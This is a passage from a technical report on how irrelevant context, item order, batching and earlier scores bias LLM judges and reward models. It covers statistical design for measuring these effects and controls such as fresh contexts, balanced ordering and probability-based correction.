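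The experimenter has to choose the equivalence margin before seeing the data, because some margin will always be wide enough to contain the result. Zhang and Yang calculated after the experiment that they could rule out an effect of the real facts as large as 0.143 standard deviations. They call this an exclusion bound, not proof of equivalence.

Narrow margins need large samples. For an 80% chance of passing the test when the true effect is zero, Lakens's formula for paired data gives

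N ≈ (1.645 + 1.282)² × (SD / margin)² ≈ 8.6 × (SD / margin)²

SD is the standard deviation of the measured valence effect across pieces of code. Under the earlier assumptions, it is 0.57 with ten runs per condition. A margin of 0.1 then requires about 276 pieces of code, so the proposed experiment uses 300. A margin of 0.05 requires about 1,100.

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) uses a similar formula with 0.842 in place of 1.282, which makes the sample 28% smaller. Singh says this sample gives 80% power, but it gives only 60%, because the estimate in an equivalence test can miss the margin on either side. Using 0.842 would be correct if the estimate could miss on only one side.

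An average change close to zero can also hide changes in individual results. Singh compared compressed language models with the originals on 1,707 combinations of model and test. In 145 of these, both versions had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of the 145 they differed on which questions they answered correctly. Stories could likewise raise some grades and lower others, leaving V at zero. The experimenter should also report how many pieces of code crossed the pass mark and compare this number with the noise floor.

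### Predictions in advance

Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses and the analysis plan before collecting data. It is particularly useful here because 12 conditions allow 66 pairwise comparisons. If nothing had any effect, on average about three of these would still be significant at the 5% level. The plan should name a few main comparisons: V without a warning, and D for each of the two warnings.

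Since sad stories might raise or lower grades, the test of V should allow for a shift in either direction. The plan can still state that opposite shifts after happy and sad stories would support misattribution, while shifts in the same direction would support a reaction to emotional content in general. It should also include a worked example, like the invented one above, to prevent the confusion over signs that makes AMEL hard to interpret.

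The meaning of D's sign depends on the direction of V. If sad stories raise grades, V is negative, and a warning that shrinks it from −0.6 to −0.3 gives a D of −0.3, although the bias has halved. The experimenter can correct for this by reversing the sign of D, but should use a pilot study to decide whether to do so. Choosing the sign after seeing the main results would make even a useless warning appear to work. If V is really zero but comes out at +0.1 or −0.1 by chance, it will probably be closer to zero in the warned condition, which looks like discounting. The same thing happens if a developer tests a warning only on the code whose grades moved most.

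A preregistered replication must also be large enough to distinguish the original effect from no effect. In an exploratory analysis, Zhang and Yang found that a short description of a proposal's real defects narrowed the gap between judge versions by 0.21 standard deviations more than another proposal's description did. In a preregistered replication with the Mistral judges, the difference was −0.08, which Zhang and Yang treat as a failure to replicate. But the replication used only 33 proposals, and its 95% interval, −0.49 to +0.33, includes the original effect, no effect and an effect in the opposite direction.

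### Testing a reward model

A reward model can be tested with only the four contexts, without the warnings. A standard reward model doesn't follow grading instructions, so it would treat a warning as one more message in the conversation. One run per context is normally enough, because the model calculates its score without random sampling.

Because a shared shift cancels, the experimenter scores a better and a worse answer to each question and records the gap between their scores in each context c:

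G(c) = r(c, better answer) − r(c, worse answer)

The valence effect on the gap is G after the positive story minus G after the negative story. The valence effect on each score is still worth reporting because some developers use thresholds or compare scores across conversations. Reward scores have no fixed unit, so dividing both effects by the standard deviation of the scores for answers to the same question makes them easier to interpret.

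The average shift in scores is a poor guide to changes in ranking. Zhang and Yang measured ranking changes with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. Replacing the Qwen judge with a new version shifted the average score by 0.33 standard deviations, and replacing the Mistral judge shifted it by 0.45. But τ between the old and new rankings was 0.61 for Qwen and 0.18 for Mistral, whose new version gave most proposals the same score.

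Rankings also need a noise floor. For a reward model, the experimenter can measure it by replacing one neutral story with another and counting how many pairs of answers change order. Repeating identical calls doesn't work because the scores are practically identical. If 4% of pairs change order between two neutral stories and 5% between a happy and a sad one, valence has little influence on the ranking.

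The choice of answers matters more for a reward model than for a judge. In a conversation with a chat assistant, the person who tells the sad story is usually the one who asks the question, so a kinder answer may deserve a higher score. The main test should therefore use answers that are equally warm but differ in correctness. A second set could contain answers that are equally correct but differ in warmth. Context is more likely to change the ranking in this second set, but such a change would not necessarily be an error.

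Some developers sample many answers and keep only the best, so the experimenter should also record how often the top answer changes. With 16 answers, the top two can swap places if they have close scores, while the other 14 stay in order. Kendall's τ would still be 0.98, but the developer would train on a different answer.

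## Controls for evaluation and training pipelines

The surest control is to keep irrelevant text out of the judge's input. Ordering, averaging and statistical correction leave the text in and only partly reduce its influence. Researchers have tested these controls mostly against the influence of earlier verdicts and scores, so how well they work against emotional context is largely inferred.

### A fresh context for each item

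If the judge receives only the rubric and one item, no other item can affect the grade. Xie and Alanwar recommend this for ambiguous items. Smaller batches are a poor substitute, since even with five items per prompt, 9–16% of decisions about harm and student answers differed from those made one at a time, compared with 12–23% at fifty items. Judges were also less accurate when they checked several rubric criteria in one call, in seven of the eight settings in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*.

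Temkit also recommends fresh contexts for important decisions, but warns that they cost more because they give up prompt caching, a discount on text the model has recently processed. This is only partly true, because the instructions are the same in every call and providers can still cache them. If the instructions have S tokens, each item has L tokens, and cached text costs a fraction c of the normal price, Xie and Alanwar put the input cost of a fresh context at

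cS + L

per item. A batch of k items in one prompt costs S/k + L per item without caching and cS/k + L with it. The table assumes 2,000 tokens of instructions, 300 per item, batches of 25, and a cached price of one tenth, which is the most that Anthropic charges, and OpenAI for its newer models.

| Arrangement | Input cost per item, in full-price tokens |
|---|---|
| Fresh context, no caching | 2,300 |
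| Fresh context, cached instructions | 500 |
| 25 items in one prompt, no caching | 380 |
| 25 items in one prompt, cached instructions | 308 |
| One chat that grows to 25 items, with all earlier text cached | 860 |

The last row matches the software company's arrangement. Each call processes the whole chat again, so a growing chat costs more than fresh contexts even with caching. Putting all the items in one prompt saves money, but only 120 to 192 tokens' worth per item. These figures exclude the output and the one-time cost of storing the cache. Providers also cache only text above a minimum length (512 to 4,096 tokens, depending on the model), and the rubric has to come before the code to be cached.

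Judging items one at a time isn't necessarily more accurate than judging them in batches. In four of Xie and Alanwar's ten combinations of model and task, when the single-item verdict differed from the majority verdict of 15 random batches, the majority matched the human label more often. Batching also slightly improved how well their larger models separated harmful from harmless comments, because these models gave many comments the same rating when rating them one at a time. Other items may therefore give a judge a useful standard of comparison. A few fixed examples in the rubric might give every item the same standard, but this is untested.

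### Removing earlier scores and metadata

A fresh context doesn't remove material that the pipeline attaches to the item itself, such as an attempt number, a previous score or a reviewer's note. A developer can easily delete these, and should also delete the word "revision", since Kapetanovic and colleagues found that it could lower a grade even without an earlier score.

Telling judges to ignore the metadata is less reliable than removing it, and even a warning that works may do no better than removal. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), judges given an incomplete record missed problems they had caught from the texts alone. When warned that the record was incomplete, Gemini and GPT-5.5 caught most or all of those problems again. But their false alarms also returned to about the earlier level, so they performed roughly as well as they would have without the record.

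Removing an earlier score from the prompt loses information if that score was accurate. To keep the information, the developer can store the score outside the prompt and average it with the new one afterwards. The new score is then still independent, and the developer rather than the judge decides how much the earlier one counts. Even with the score removed, the item itself can reveal the earlier result. For example, a code comment such as "fixed the three bugs from the last review" reveals the earlier rejection, and deleting the comment would change the item under review.

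### Passing only the conversation the criteria need

When the company grades production readiness, it can leave out the message about the dog, but it has to include the earlier message requiring the code to run offline. Developers therefore have to choose which parts of a conversation the judge receives.

Giving evaluators the needed facts in a short, plain form can improve grading. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2025) supplemented vague requests with invented follow-up questions and answers, such as whether a pumpkin pie needed to be gluten-free. Agreement between evaluators rose by 3 to 10 percentage points, and their explanations dealt more with content and less with style. The added context could also reverse which of two models won. A list of questions and answers also leaves little room for a conversation's emotional tone.

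However, judges can struggle to use relevant context. *Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 2,000 pairs of answers whose quality depended on a supplied text. The best model, OpenAI's o1, chose the right answer consistently for only about 55% of the pairs. Those models are now old, but a developer should still check that a judge uses the facts it receives.

### When the grade depends on the history

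The last message in a multi-turn conversation may make little sense alone. In the study of request details described earlier, Tannenbaum found that only about 26% of conversations with such details had all of them in the final message.

In *Beyond the Final Prompt*, Tannenbaum (2026) then measured how much the missing context changes a model's answers. GPT-5.4-mini answered the final messages of 180 conversations under three conditions: with the full conversation, without the earlier turns, and with a summary of at most 160 words in place of the earlier turns. GPT-5.5 judged how well each answer satisfied the request and whether the answers differed enough to change what the user would do.

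| Input | Satisfaction (0–4) | Answers materially different from the full-conversation answer |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 3.80 | – |
| Final message and summary | 3.78 | 30.8% |
| Final message only | 3.31 | 44.7% |

The summary restored nearly all of the average quality. The 30.8% probably overstates what the summary lost, because Tannenbaum generated only one answer per condition, and two answers to the same full conversation might also differ materially. The experiment did not measure how often that happens.

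Keeping the full history doesn't guarantee good grading either. *AMULET* (Ramnath, Mudgil and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o on choosing between two replies in conversations with at least four user messages. On a test set from Anthropic, GPT-4o picked the reply that people preferred, in both orders of presentation, 55.7% of the time. This rose to 59.8% when it first classified the purpose of each message, such as asking a question or giving feedback. Combining this step with a comparison of the replies' relevance, clarity and similar qualities raised it to 62.6%. On another dataset, however, classifying the messages lowered accuracy from 75.1% to 72.7%.

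In that experiment, the judge still had the whole conversation in front of it. A two-pass procedure would separate the analysis from the grading. This is an untested proposal:

1. One model reads the conversation, but not the answer or any earlier grades. It lists what the answer must do and records which user message each requirement came from.
2. A judge in a fresh context receives the rubric, the list, the final message and the answer, but not the rest of the conversation.

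Tannenbaum's instructions for the summary are a good starting point. They covered goals, constraints, corrections, accepted and rejected choices, and unresolved questions, and required the model to separate the assistant's proposals from the user's requirements and add no facts. The list should keep alternatives in their original order so that a reference like "the second one" remains clear. The same list can be used for every answer to a message, so the extra call is needed only once per message.

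The model that extracts the requirements still reads the sad story, so it could pass the tone on to the judge. It might write "The grieving user urgently needs working code" rather than a neutral requirement such as "The code must run offline". Removing emotional words would not be enough, because the model might also soften "must run offline" to "should preferably run offline", or omit a demanding requirement. The judge would then grade too leniently while following its instructions exactly, and the bias would be harder to notice because it would look like a legitimate criterion.

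To check for this, a developer could take versions of a conversation that differ only in the story's tone, extract a list of requirements from each version, and have the judge grade the same answer against each list. When the criterion is safety, the list must include distressing facts, because omitting a user's disclosure of suicidal thoughts could do far more harm than a slight shift in tone.

### Random and balanced order

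If items have to share a conversation, the developer can still choose their order. Temkit tested the effect of order with GPT-4.1 Nano, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3.5 4B. Each model judged all 21 items from a domain in one conversation, so the history contained its own earlier verdicts. In the fixed order, seven clearly good items came first, followed by seven ambiguous and seven clearly bad ones. In the balanced order, Temkit interleaved items with expected "yes" and "no" verdicts. The test used three domains, with ten runs of each order per model, for a total of 3,780 calls.

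| | Fixed order | Balanced order |
|---|---|---|
| Mean bias score, relative to fresh verdicts | −0.015 (p = 0.31) | −0.116 (p < 0.00000001) |
| Correlation between position and rate of "no" | 0.86 | −0.25 (p = 0.28) |

In the fixed order, the rate of "no" rose from 0.07 near the start to 1.0 by position 14. Temkit attributes this drift to the models' own verdicts, but acknowledges in an appendix that the items were also getting worse. The change in the items is enough to explain the drift. Temkit counts positions from 0, so position 14 is where the clearly bad items begin. A judge with no memory that accepted every good item, rejected every bad one and split evenly on the ambiguous ones would produce a correlation of 0.94, higher than the one Temkit observed.

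Interleaving removed the trend, but it would have done so even for a judge with no memory, because the bad items no longer came last. The average difference from fresh verdicts was about 12 percentage points with interleaving, compared with 1.5 in the fixed order. Opposite shifts on different items may have cancelled out in the fixed-order average, so sorting isn't necessarily better. Still, the test provides no evidence that interleaving reduces bias. A better test would place the same item early in some conversations and late in others, and compare each verdict with the item's fresh one.

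Random order is more useful when a developer grades the same items repeatedly. Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 accept or reject the same 30 research proposals in 200 random orders. Gemini accepted 73.0% of proposals that followed a rejection and 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance. Up to 3.4 points of this gap could appear even if earlier decisions had no effect, because a proposal can't follow itself, which makes the proposals that can follow an accepted one slightly weaker on average. But after a statistical adjustment for each proposal's quality, all three judges were still more likely to accept a proposal after a rejection than after an acceptance.

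Over many random orders, each item follows a similar mix of verdicts. A Williams square balances the orders exactly at no extra cost, so each item appears equally often in every position and equally often directly after every other item. In Li and Ding's simulations with six items, it raised the chance of finding the best one by 1.2 to 3.1 percentage points for a judge modelled on Claude and made no detectable difference for one modelled on Gemini.

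Averages over random orders can still mislead a developer who compares two groups of items. Li and Ding simulated groups with the same average quality on their model's underlying scale but different spreads. A test of average acceptance rates wrongly found a difference in quality in 18.1% of simulations with 30 batches and 54.9% with 150, against a target of 5%. The error comes from converting quality into a yes/no rate, so it would occur even if the items did not influence each other. Fitting a statistical model to the individual verdicts kept the error rate near the target, given enough batches. A developer who only wants to know which group the judge accepts more often can still compare the acceptance rates.

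### Grading in several contexts and averaging

Repeated grading reduces the influence of a batch, but it is expensive. Xie and Alanwar graded each batch in nine orders and took majority votes. Voting over three orders left 71–76% of the disagreements between two random batches, and voting over all nine left 52–60%. Reordering a batch doesn't change which items are in it, so their influence remains. Voting over 15 different batches lowered disagreement with single-item verdicts only from 16.0% to 12.6%. At the prices in the example above, grading a cached batch in nine orders would take 2,772 tokens per item, more than five times as many as using a fresh context.

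Averaging works best when two versions of the input have equal and opposite biases. Soumik applied this to position bias by presenting each pair of answers in both orders and recording a tie if the verdicts disagreed, which doubles the number of judge calls. A sad story has no exact opposite. If a sad story lowers a grade by 0.5 and a happy story raises it by 0.1, the average of the two grades is still 0.2 too low.

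### Correction from output probabilities

*RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026) corrects a model's general preference for one option, such as "yes". It averages the log-probability the model gives each option over a small set of questions in which each option is correct equally often. It then subtracts each option's average from that option's log-probability on all remaining questions.

Suppose the averages are −0.5 for "yes" and −1.5 for "no". For a new item, the model gives −0.6 to "yes" and −0.8 to "no", so it would answer "yes". Subtracting the averages gives −0.1 for "yes" and +0.7 for "no", so the answer becomes "no".

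Temkit suggests this method for pipelines that can't use fresh contexts, but nobody appears to have tested it on context effects. The calibration questions would have to follow the same kind of history as the items, and the method could still remove only a shift that all items share. Xie and Alanwar tried a comparable correction, moving the cut-off until batches produced as many positive verdicts as single-item grading. Votes over 15 batches had left 12.6% disagreement, and the correction lowered this only to 10.4%, so most of it was specific to individual items. The method also requires access to the model's probabilities, which is awkward if the judge writes out its reasoning before the verdict.

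### Monitoring the rate of acceptances

Monitoring can reveal a problem but not correct it. Temkit recommends tracking each session's acceptance rate and looking for values far from the usual rate. A run of bad submissions would trigger the same alarm as a biased judge, and small shifts are hard to detect. If the usual rate is 60%, a drop of five percentage points stays within two standard deviations until the session has nearly 400 verdicts.

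Some judges also vary in strictness from one batch to the next. According to Li and Ding's model, if GPT-5.4-mini accepts a proposal half the time in an average batch, it would accept it about 75% of the time in a batch one standard deviation more lenient and about 25% of the time in a batch one standard deviation stricter. Changes to individual decisions can also cancel out in the overall rate. In Xie and Alanwar's experiment, batching left GLM-4's overall rate of harmful verdicts unchanged, yet a new batch changed 16% of its decisions.

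Regrading a fixed set of reference items is a better check, because their quality doesn't change. Zhang and Yang recommend it before a developer replaces a judge. If only the average score has moved, the developer can adjust the scores. If the rankings have changed, the developer needs to rescore the old items, and if the new judge no longer separates good items from bad, the developer should not use it. A developer could also use the reference items to detect context effects by grading them in a copy of a live session and comparing the scores with their fresh-context baseline, though this use is untested. Grading them in the live session itself would add them to the context for later items.

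### Controls for reward models

The easiest control for a reward model is to compare scores only between answers to the same message in the same context, so that any shift the context causes in all the scores cancels out. Developers who filter training examples could keep the highest-scoring answer from each conversation instead of every answer above a common threshold. This would keep sad conversations in the training data, but it would also keep an answer from conversations where every answer is bad. Comparing scores within a context also can't remove an interaction, in which the context favours one answer over another.

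Augmentation with irrelevant context is aimed at interactions, where the context changes which answer the model prefers. The developer copies a training pair, inserts an irrelevant story before the question and keeps the original preference label, so that the model learns to ignore the story when comparing the answers. Nobody appears to have tested this with emotional conversations, but related methods exist. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) pairs two answers with an unrelated question and labels them a tie, so that the model learns not to reward features such as bullet points in an answer that doesn't address the question. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) describes adding one to three competing instructions and up to three irrelevant pieces of data to training examples without changing the target output. That method trains a language model to follow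 the right instruction and doesn't train a reward model.

Augmented pairs would not remove a shared shift, since it cancels in standard training. A developer who needs comparable scores across conversations could add a penalty for any change in an answer's score:

loss = −log σ(r(c, a) − r(c, b)) + λ[(r(c, a) − r(c₀, a))² + (r(c, b) − r(c₀, b))²]

Here a is the preferred answer, c is the context with the irrelevant story, c₀ is the same context without it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This proposal is also untested.

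Either method could teach a reward model to ignore all earlier messages, so the training data would need pairs in which an earlier message, such as a requirement that the code run offline, reverses the preference. The story also has to be irrelevant to the choice between the answers. Otherwise, keeping the original label could train the model to disregard a good reason for preferring the kinder reply.
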